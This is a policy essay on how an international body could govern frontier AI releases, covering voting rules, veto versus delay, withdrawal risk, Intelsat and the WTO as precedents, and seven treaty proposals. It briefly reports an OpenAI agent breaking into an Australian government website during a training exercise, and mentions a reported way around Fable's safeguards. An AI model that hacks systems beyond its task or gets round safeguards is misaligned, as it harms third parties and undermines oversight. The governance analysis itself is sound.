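The US government showed how easily it could end such access in June 2026, when its order blocking foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department issued the order three days after the models' release, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered even the company's foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that earlier controls had focused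 on the chips and tools behind AI.

The UK institute's testers, who had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, were also foreign nationals, and Anthropic's description of the order mentions no exception for allied governments. A cleared representative from Kenya or Norway would have been in the same position. Because the models were off for everyone, losing the right to test them mattered less than usual. An order that shut out foreign testers while the company kept using the model internally would be more dangerous.

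A treaty could state that if a frontier state suspends a representative's access to a model, the model's release must wait until access resumes. Washington could still break the treaty, but doing so would also hurt its own company. Testing early would also help, because the board would keep its results even if a government later withdrew access to the model.

### Whether secrecy hides self-interest

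Governments and companies have reasons to exaggerate hazards. A secret test can hide a weak safeguard or a favour to a national champion. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the June order. It said the government had given it only spoken evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also said that other public models could do the same. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but outsiders could not tell.

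The hazard tiers offer a partial check on secrecy, because they show which secrets need the most justification. Publishing the harm level poses almost no danger, yet the American threshold for "covered frontier models" was still classified in August. The US government might reply that a public threshold would show rivals which abilities it fears most, or help developers stay just below it. Those are reasons to hide the exact test, but they hardly justify hiding the level of harm from countries that might suffer it.

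Some secrecy is clearly justified. If Norwegian inspectors had learned how to build a warhead, both Norway and the United Kingdom would have broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A board could separate necessary secrecy from secrecy that is merely convenient for the developer by letting any member challenge a classification before three security-cleared experts from different regions. The experts would have 48 hours to rule, and the developer would have to name the harm that publication could cause. If it could not, the board would publish the information.

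A representative who cannot explain her vote is harder to hold accountable. If Kenya's member votes to release a model that later shuts down a hospital in Nairobi, her parliament cannot find out whether she was careless, misled or under pressure. If she represents twenty countries, the other nineteen did not appoint her.

In some British security cases, a "special advocate" with clearance sees the secret evidence on a suspect's behalf but afterwards generally cannot discuss the case with him. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. A government on an AI board could claim a similar minimum: the type of harm, the number of attempts and successes, how much access the testers had, and whether any of them dissented.

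Governments could also settle the value judgment in public before their representative sees anything secret. Kenya, for example, might announce that it will oppose release if a model succeeds in more than 5 per cent of attacks with its safeguards off, unless someone outside the company has tested those safeguards. Kenyans could debate that rule, and their representative would only have to report whether the facts met it. She would still need discretion when a test found something unexpected. She should record her full reasons for those votes under seal, and the board should publish them once the hazard has passed. That might take a few months for a software flaw, but her reasons might never be safe to publish in full if they concern a biological weapon.

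## Voice, veto and the risk that frontier states leave

An AI board can delay, retest or refuse a frontier state's models only while that state accepts its rules. The more control non-developer states have, the less reason the United States and China have to join or stay. A frontier state gains from membership as long as

B − C > O

where B is the benefit of belonging, C is the cost of the constraints it accepts, and O is what it could get outside. B has four main parts. Rivals must follow the same rules, the state's companies can sell in members' markets, foreign governments are readier to accept its models, and it hears early about dangerous models elsewhere. O might include deals with a few allies, export controls against rivals, and sales to countries that never joined.

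In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a dissatisfied member can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice), and that the others listen more closely to a member who might leave. A frontier state can do either, but Kenya has only voice, because resigning from a board would not protect its hospitals from attack. Hirschman also argued that voice weakens when the members best able to complain have an alternative. Britain's institute already tests American models under a voluntary arrangement, so Britain needs a strong board less than Kenya does.

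### A veto that leaves its holders worse off

Suppose a frontier state's developers want to release four models a year that worry other countries. Membership gives that state 10 units of benefit a year: 4 from rivals' restraint, 3 from market access, 2 from warnings and 1 from legitimacy. Outside the institution, it would get 3. Delaying a model by a month reduces the benefit of membership by 0.5 units, and refusing one reduces it by 2.

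In an invented example, each model would do 5 units of harm in non-developer states if it were released immediately. A month to install updates would prevent 2 of those units, and refusing the release would prevent all 5. The example shows how a stronger power over releases can achieve less than a weaker one.

| | Power to delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of membership (B) | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of using the power four times (C) | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
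| B − C | 8 | 2 |
| Value of staying outside (O) | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier state's choice | Stays | Leaves |
| Harm prevented | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 |

The veto would have prevented 20 units of harm if the frontier state had stayed. Non-developer states can't know O exactly, so choosing a veto would be a gamble. If the frontier state accepts a veto with probability *p*, the veto prevents 20*p* units on average, which is more than a guaranteed 8 units when *p* is above 40 per cent.

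Different assumptions change the result:

| What changes | Power to delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Large markets refuse models from non-members, so O falls to 1 | Stays, 8 prevented | Stays, 20 prevented |
| A month's warning prevents only 0.5 units per model | Stays, 2 prevented | Leaves, 0 prevented |
| A rival stays out, so B falls to 6 and each delay costs 1 | Leaves, 0 prevented | Leaves, 0 prevented |

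In the first case the veto is clearly better. In the second the veto is worth the risk if the frontier state has more than a 10 per cent chance of staying. Biological weapons could be an example of the second case, since a country cannot develop and distribute a vaccine in a month. In the third, even a month's delay does too much damage, because a company in a rival state can use that time to catch up.

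The example also assumes that non-developer states can prevent nothing once the frontier state leaves. If they could prevent more than 8 units by acting together, they would lose nothing by insisting on a veto.

### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said his country was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the technology's growth, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

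His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the Security Council a fuller argument the next day. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He also cited Washington's existing work, such as testing new models with their developers and coordinating repairs to software flaws. According to The Indian Express, he said that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and urged international bodies to help countries build their own expertise.

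A serious democratic argument is that Americans could not vote out a board of foreign governments whose AI policy they disliked, as they can their own government. Those foreign governments would also lose little if a delay let a Chinese company overtake an American one. Trump again rejected global regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly warned such regulation could hold the United States back in its race with China.

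Kratsios's advice works less well for harm that starts abroad. While the Security Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. Australia can regulate how its hospitals use AI, but it had no say over a training exercise inside an American company.

Washington accepts some cooperation, including the proposed incident channel with China. But a board that could delay American releases, even by a month, is the kind of regulation Trump rejects. Based on his administration's stated position, the United States would not join even the weaker arrangement in the example.

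China's government speaks much more favourably of shared rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. President Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July. In Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

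In these reported remarks, neither man offered to slow Chinese development or to let other governments hold back a Chinese model. Fu wanted development and security to have equal importance. He also promoted open-source AI, which could cause conflict because the rules proposed earlier are strictest about publishing a model's weights. China may therefore find a board much less attractive once it votes on a Chinese release than while it is mainly a forum for criticising American dominance.

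The two countries also have different alternatives to membership. The United States can already restrain China through export controls, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that it tightened them days before the Shenzhen summit. This raises O for Washington, because it gets part of the benefit of restraining its rivals without accepting limits itself. China has no comparable leverage over American developers, so it has more to gain from a treaty that binds both.

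### The case for a veto

The argument for a veto starts from the claim that a company should need people's permission before exposing them to a small chance of catastrophe for its own ends. Compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for permission, since no developer could pay for the damage of a pandemic and the people who died could not be compensated. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that its members faced a threat "that none can contain alone". If that is right, a state cannot protect itself through measures at home and needs a way to refuse the risk at its source.

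Defenders of a veto can add that governments without power are easy to ignore. Argentina had the right to be consulted about Uruguay's pulp mill, but the mill still stands. Powerful states do not rely on consultation when their own interests are at stake. The United States has a veto at the Security Council and over major decisions at the International Monetary Fund.

A veto can also work without anyone using it. Suppose that, to avoid refusal, developers add safeguards they would not have added if merely asked. These reduce the frontier state's benefit by 1 unit per model and prevent 4 of the 5 units of harm from each. Membership is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the state stays, and non-developer states avoid 16 units of harm, twice as much as with delays.

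The principle is persuasive, but a right to refuse a risk works only if it binds whoever creates the risk. A patient who refuses an operation does not have it, but if Kenya vetoes a model and the United States leaves the board, the company can still release the model, and Kenya may also lose its early warning. A veto is therefore best justified where the frontier state is likely to stay or where delaying the release would be almost useless.

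If non-developer states give up a power whenever the United States threatens to leave, they encourage it to make more threats. How much they should concede depends on how often it would carry out those threats.

### How often states leave

States rarely withdraw from international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. They estimate that governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. About half of those that do leave later return.

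The 90 per cent of withdrawal threats that states did not carry out include some that won concessions, so the figure does not show how many were bluffs. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The United States won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the notice period ended.

Evidence from past withdrawals is mixed on whether a frontier state would leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that countries are more likely to leave an organisation when their preferences have moved away from those of other members and when their relative power is declining. US preferences on AI have moved away from those of other states, but by Trump's account US power is not declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found no systematic link between exit and an organisation's authority. That is encouraging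 for a strong board, but political scientists dispute the finding, and few of the organisations studied could have stopped a great power's leading companies from selling their main product.

The United States' choices suggest that it values the power to block decisions. In January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, but only a handful of these were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations it belonged to. It stayed in the UN, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes.

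WHO gave the United States no such protection. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, but the notice had to run for a year, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, criticising WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments, and the United States left a year later, in January 2026.

It had also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025, a day before the deadline. The administration described them as a threat to American control of health policy. Yet WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding, as they were before the amendments. A frontier state may therefore leave even when the legal constraint is slight, if its leaders believe the burden is heavy or gain politically from leaving.

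After announcing its exit, the United States began making health agreements with individual African countries, starting with Kenya in December 2025. These deals are part of O for the United States, but they require Kenya to bargain alone with a much stronger government.

An exit can also help the states that remain. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the 2025 pandemic treaty might have been impossible if the United States had still been part of the negotiations. But the treaty does not bind the United States, and the same gap would matter more in an AI agreement because most frontier developers are there. A powerful state's departure can encourage others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years.

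A frontier state's eventual return would be little comfort. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly because it did not want China to shape standards in its absence. AI developers can release many generations of models during a five-year absence like that one.

The withdrawal data also leave out states that never join. The United States took part in the International Seabed Authority as a provisional member from 1994 to 1998, but it never ratified the treaty or became a full member, despite the concessions to industrial states. A veto could similarly keep states from joining an AI board, and withdrawal data would not show this.

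### Intelsat, where the United States accepted limits

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Instead, it founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons for this choice. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race, influence in developing countries and an alternative to a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and agree on radio frequencies.

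Each member's votes were based on its expected use of the satellite system, which gave the United States about 60 per cent. The rules capped the combined share of later members so that the American share would stay just above half. The United States could therefore win ordinary votes alone, but not the most important ones. The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists fourteen matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, on which the largest voter needed support from other members who together held at least 12.5 per cent of the votes.

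The Europeans could block such a decision if they stayed united, because Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent. But for some decisions about the first satellites, the extra support required fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead if Canada, Japan and Australia all agreed, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions unless they won over one of the three.

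These terms were temporary. The Europeans accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate, and new rules took effect in February 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no member of the governing board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much its country used the system. An important decision needed one of two majorities:

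- two thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors;
- all the governors except three, whatever their share of the votes.

With 40 per cent of the vote, the United States could block the first kind of majority alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. It had given up a guaranteed veto, yet it remained a member until Intelsat became a private company in 2001, 37 years after the first agreement.

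Intelsat shows that a leading state will share control when it needs something from its partners. AI gives some countries similar leverage. Forethought points to the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, which supply equipment and chips that American developers cannot yet replace, but Kenya has nothing equivalent. The United States also kept developing countries out of the first Intelsat negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country. The limits it accepted on its control mainly benefited rich allies.

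Intelsat also sold a service that its members wanted to expand, whereas an AI board would sometimes stop its members' companies from selling one. The Americans expected their technical lead to shrink, so they accepted less influence later in exchange for control early on. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to do the same. Intelsat's promise to renegotiate is still worth copying. Non-developer states could begin with a power to delay, and the treaty could require a conference within three years to decide whether to strengthen that power.

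### Ways to soften the choice

Four devices can give non-developer states more power without making a frontier state's exit as likely.

| Device | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power to delay | Lowers C | Little use when preparation takes longer than the delay |
| Escape clause | Lowers C when the constraint hurts most | Frequent use can empty the rule |
| Long withdrawal notice | Postpones O | May discourage joining, and a departing state may stop complying |
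| Benefits confined to members | Raises B compared with O | Costs members money and invites retaliation |

An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. WTO rules, for example, allow a government to restrict imports for a limited time if a sudden increase seriously harms a domestic industry. The United States used this clause to impose tariffs on steel in March 2002 and remained a WTO member throughout the dispute that followed. WTO judges ruled that it had not met the conditions, and President Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, after the EU had prepared to retaliate.

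On an AI board, a frontier state could override one refusal a year by declaring a specific national emergency. In the example, three refusals would then stand, preventing 15 units of harm. The frontier state would lose 6 units from them, but membership would still be worth 4, compared with 3 outside. The override should cover only models on the company's own servers, because nobody could recall published weights when the emergency ended. During the emergency, other members could keep the model out of their markets.

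Notice periods for withdrawal vary widely. Intelsat's first agreement required only three months, though a departing member had to pay what it owed and a share of future costs from existing contracts. Most organisations require six months to a year. The Paris climate agreement barred members from giving notice for three years and then made them wait another year, so the first American withdrawal did not take effect until November 2020, and Biden brought the country back 107 days later. The long notice period kept the United States a member, but the Trump administration had stopped pursuing the country's climate target long before the withdrawal took effect.

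Even so, a year in which the frontier state obeyed the rules would be valuable. A veto would prevent 20 units of harm during that year and none afterwards. A power to delay would need two and a half years to prevent as much. A treaty could also keep existing restrictions in force after a withdrawal, so a state could not leave just to release one disputed model.

Confining benefits to members does most to change states' incentives to join or leave. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a commercial reason to join. The United States is using a milder form of this approach. Its November declaration on AI supply chains has nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. No African, Latin American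 or EU country was among them.

The most valuable benefit an AI board could reserve for members would be access to large markets. If the EU, India, Japan and Brazil refused models from states outside the treaty, a US withdrawal would cost American companies far more than a month's delay would. But businesses in those markets would lose access to American models, and Washington could respond with tariffs, as well as the sanctions and port fees it threatened over shipping emissions. The board should share safety warnings with non-members too. If it learned that a model could shut down hospitals, withholding the warning from a non-member would punish patients for their government's decision, and an attack that began there could spread to members.

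## How published proposals for an international AI body divide authority

Several published proposals would create an international body or agreement for AI, but few of them settle how a non-developer state's vote would count. Seven cover most of the range:

- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. A linked Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states that do not meet the agency's standards.
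- Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government testing institutes would judge models, and states would have to pause the development of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* outlines a forum linked to the G20 in which companies would vote alongside governments. SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American think tank.
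- *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that could write safety standards.
- *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a campaign, launched in September 2025, for a binding agreement on what AI must never do.
- Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a 2025 framework for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, that would put the United Nations at the centre.
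- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit.

| Proposal | Who may join | Who sets thresholds | Who makes determinations | Voting rule | What a non-developer state gets | Cost of leaving or staying out |
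|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Probably US allies, without China | The agency, by harmonising national rules | National regulators, which the agency monitors | None given | Shared benefits, and chips if it complies | No large purchases of advanced chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States, including the US and China | Testing institutes | Testing institutes | None given | A role if it has an institute | None given |
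| SCSP | G20 members, other states with large developers, and the developers | All members | National regulators, under peer review | Weighted votes, no majority given | At least one vote if it is a member | No exit rule; rule-breakers may lose investment |
| *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* | Depends on the group | Each group, through voluntary standards | Not covered | Equal votes in the most inclusive group | A vote in that group only | None, as standards are voluntary |
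| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | States, perhaps starting with a few | Negotiators, with scientists | National regulators and an independent body | None given | A place in the negotiations | None given |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | UN members | A UN platform | Joint monitoring and assessment | No seats or votes in the plans for representation | Hearings and supervisory rights | Damage to its reputation |
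| Scher and colleagues | All states, led by the US and China | The agreement, which a US-China council governs | Coalition authorities | Power stays with a few states | Protection, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Sanctions, chip controls and possibly disruption of its AI projects |

Four of the seven proposals do not specify a decision rule: Belfield's agency, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the red-lines call and the UN-centred framework's plans for representation. SCSP's forum has a formula for weighting votes but does not specify the majority needed to pass a decision.

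### Thresholds based on computing power

Most proposals for an AI treaty set the threshold by the computing power used in training, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Checking whether a model has crossed it is mostly arithmetic, so whoever chooses the number holds the main power. The thresholds they reviewed range ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The lowest comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which would have the treaty's members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

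A ministry without evaluators could follow an argument about a compute threshold of 10^21 or 10^25 more easily than one about browser attacks. But a fixed threshold allows more capable models as training methods improve, and two researchers cited in the review think thresholds may need revising every couple of months, which is too often for an annual meeting to keep up. Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Belfield agrees that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but points out that governments often learn of them only after a model has been trained or even released.

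### Protection without a vote

The American non-profit's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would have protected Kenya from GPT-6 Astra more completely than the others, but it would have given Kenya almost no say. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the 10^24 limit, and Astra almost certainly used far more. Astra would not have been trained, tested or released if the agreement had been in force before its training began.

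Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing Executive Council. The Council could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", which might describe the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Kenya. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be easier to adapt if fewer governments have to consent to changes.

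They also argue that a halt by the United States and China alone would fail, because the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their plan therefore requires nearly every government to comply, though only a few would make the decisions. For example, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit could affect a university in Nairobi as well as OpenAI.

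A small council is better suited to making urgent decisions than to revising the limit. If the United States and China agreed to raise the limit tenfold, the countries that had accepted inspections in return for protection could not stop them. Some governments might still prefer this arrangement to a vote on a board that cannot stop a dangerous model. But they would be relying on two rivals to keep supporting the halt, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not yet exist.

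### Votes for companies

The body SCSP proposes would admit all G20 members, plus any other state that is home to a developer above a set level of computing power. Those developers would also become voting members. Governments together would have twice as many votes as the companies. Each government would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many qualifying companies are based in its country.

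The value of that minimum depends on the number of votes per company, which SCSP does not specify. Suppose the 19 countries in the G20 join without its two regional unions, and twelve companies qualify, eight American and four Chinese. The 17 countries other than the United States and China get one vote each.

| | One vote per company | Ten votes per company |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 120 |
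| United States and China | 7 | 223 |
| The 17 other countries | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 36 | 360 |
| Share held by the 17 | 47% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, the US government and the eight American companies would together have about 64 per cent of the votes, enough to win any decision that needed a simple majority.

The forum would write standards for national regulators to apply, and members would review one another's regulators. Brazil or India could therefore have voted on the standard for cyberattack capability and later questioned how American officials applied it to Astra, but neither could have delayed Astra's release. OpenAI would also have voted on the standard. Kenya belongs to the G20 only through the African Union, so it would have had no vote of its own.

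SCSP wants to include companies because they are driving the technology. It also wants China in the forum, even at the risk of deadlock, so that Beijing does not organise a rival one. Neither reason supports including a country that has no large developer and is outside the G20, although a model may affect that country just as much.

### Testing institutes as judges

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would give non-developer states more influence over determinations, provided they have a testing institute. These institutes would set and revise the computing threshold and test any model above it during development, with partial or full access to its inner workings. In Astra's case, British testers could have had a right to examine the model well before OpenAI's warning on 7 August. A finding of unacceptable risk would have obliged the United States to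 pause both the model's development and its release.

The treaty does not specify what happens if the institutes disagree. One provision requires that they "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Another requires a pause if they "determine" that it does. Suppose the British institute had thought Astra's safeguards too weak, the American one had thought them adequate, and the others had been undecided. Astra would have failed the first requirement, because not all the institutes were convinced, but it would not have triggered a pause, because they had not jointly determined that the risk was unacceptable. Without a voting rule to settle the matter, the American government could have chosen the reading it preferred.

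Tests alone might also fail to convince the institutes. In 2024 Britain's institute cautioned that evaluations could not yet certify that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues would therefore let institutes demand a safety case, in which the developer uses several kinds of evidence to show that the risk is below a stated level. This helps outsiders by putting the burden of proof on the developer, but someone still has to judge the evidence. Kenya has no dedicated institute, so it would need a share in a pooled one, and the treaty would have to recognise that institute as an equal.

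*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* also gives these institutes a central part, but in writing voluntary standards. It rates three possible groups:

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and ten like-minded countries, including the US | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, with or without the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
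| The existing international standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are judgments, and the ones for legitimacy are hard to defend. The like-minded group gets a "Low" in the paper's table, but according to the text, its exclusivity might only "slightly decrease" its legitimacy. Adding China raises the rating to "Medium", although according to the paper those talks would probably take place behind closed doors and leave out most of the world. China's agreement would make a standard more widely accepted without giving Kenya any more say.

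The low rating for the inclusive committee's responsiveness is fairer, but part of the delay comes from procedures such as the five-year revision cycle. The committee had 39 participating members in 2024, each with an equal vote, while the Montreal Protocol has far more parties and adjusts its limits faster. The committee's low expertise could also be partly fixed by having testing institutes advise its members, as the paper suggests.

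The paper gives authority over thresholds to the like-minded group because thresholds should reflect its members' shared values and appetite for risk. Those shared views would make agreement easier, but other countries would object to thresholds based on them. Eleven mostly rich members may agree on how much danger to accept without knowing how much a hospital in Nairobi can withstand. In Astra's case, the inclusive committee could have given some poorer countries a vote on how to test for cyberattack capability, but none of the three groups could have stopped the release.

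### The red lines due by the end of 2026

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines and have them working, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. In its detailed plan, the campaign hoped for less by the same date, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them.

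By late July 2026 the organisers had engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and reported six workshops in five countries. Participants repeatedly named the same six dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, but the organisers reported no agreement between governments. Given President Trump's opposition, an agreement that includes the United States is very unlikely before the deadline.

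The campaign wants the treaty's members to set up an independent oversight body but does not propose how that body would vote. It also does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. One of its examples would ban the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Astra might have been capable enough to fall under this ban, but OpenAI could have replied that the release was controlled because it limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. A state with no frontier developers would have had a say under this rule only if it had a vote on what "uncontrolled" means.

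The campaign also treats company policies as early versions of red lines. It quotes an OpenAI rule that called for halting development of models with critical cyber capabilities until the company had specified sufficient safeguards. In Astra's case, the rule worked as a threshold, not a red line, because OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were sufficient.

The organisers suggest that if the largest powers refuse to join, other countries could go first, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning landmines. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A red-lines treaty without the United States could keep Astra out of its members' markets but could not stop OpenAI from building it.

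### Hearings at the United Nations

The framework led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh deals most fully with who takes part. It criticises a system in which a few technologically advanced countries write the rules and others bear the cost of complying. It proposes hearings to review how international bodies reach major decisions, lighter duties for less developed countries, and a right for affected parties to supervise risk management.

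These rights would let Kenya question a decision but would not give it a vote. A hearing might have examined how the UN platform wrote its rule on cyberattack capability, but the proposal does not clearly cover a company's finding about one model. The framework also calls for an emergency mechanism that could halt dangerous deployments, which would have been more useful in August. It does not specify who could trigger that mechanism or whether a frontier state could block it. Several Chinese developers, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, contributed to the framework, which raises the question of whether they expect it to apply to their own releases.

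China has separately proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The framework, dated November 2025, still described it as a proposal. The organization's value to states without frontier developers would depend largely on whether they could outvote China in decisions about a Chinese model.

### Penalties for leaving

Belfield proposes the clearest penalty for staying out of an agreement. States that did not join the agency or meet its standards could not import large quantities of advanced chips. Stockpiling would not help them for long, because each generation of chips is soon out of date. The penalty would require cooperation from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

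The penalty would put strong pressure on countries that buy chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but very little on the United States, which would lead the scheme, so it does little to deter the exit that matters most for Astra. In theory the Dutch and Taiwanese could withhold supplies from American companies, but Belfield's plan builds on existing American export controls and expects the suppliers to act as allies. He accepts that critics may see an unfair divide between states, as they do in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that current controls already shut some countries out, and that his agreement would at least give them a way back in.

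In the fullest version of Belfield's plan, American regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to allow Astra's release, and the agency would check only that their regulatory system met common standards. An ally such as Britain could help write those standards and run some of the tests. Kenya might receive training and access to computing power, but the plan includes no way for it to contest the American decision. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to develop, and notes that the IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections 13 years after its founding.

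A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would put more pressure on a state with frontier developers. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an international organisation would certify countries that enforce its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States lost its certification, American companies could lose customers in every certified country. Like other market bans, the restrictions would work only if large markets took part.

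The other penalties are weaker. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would rate countries' participation and link the results to their international reputation, to discourage arbitrary withdrawal. A poor rating would probably worry Kenya more than the United States. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no withdrawal rule, although it could require a frontier state to stop developing its most valuable model. Without a notice period, the United States might try to leave on the day the institutes ruled against Astra and let OpenAI continue.
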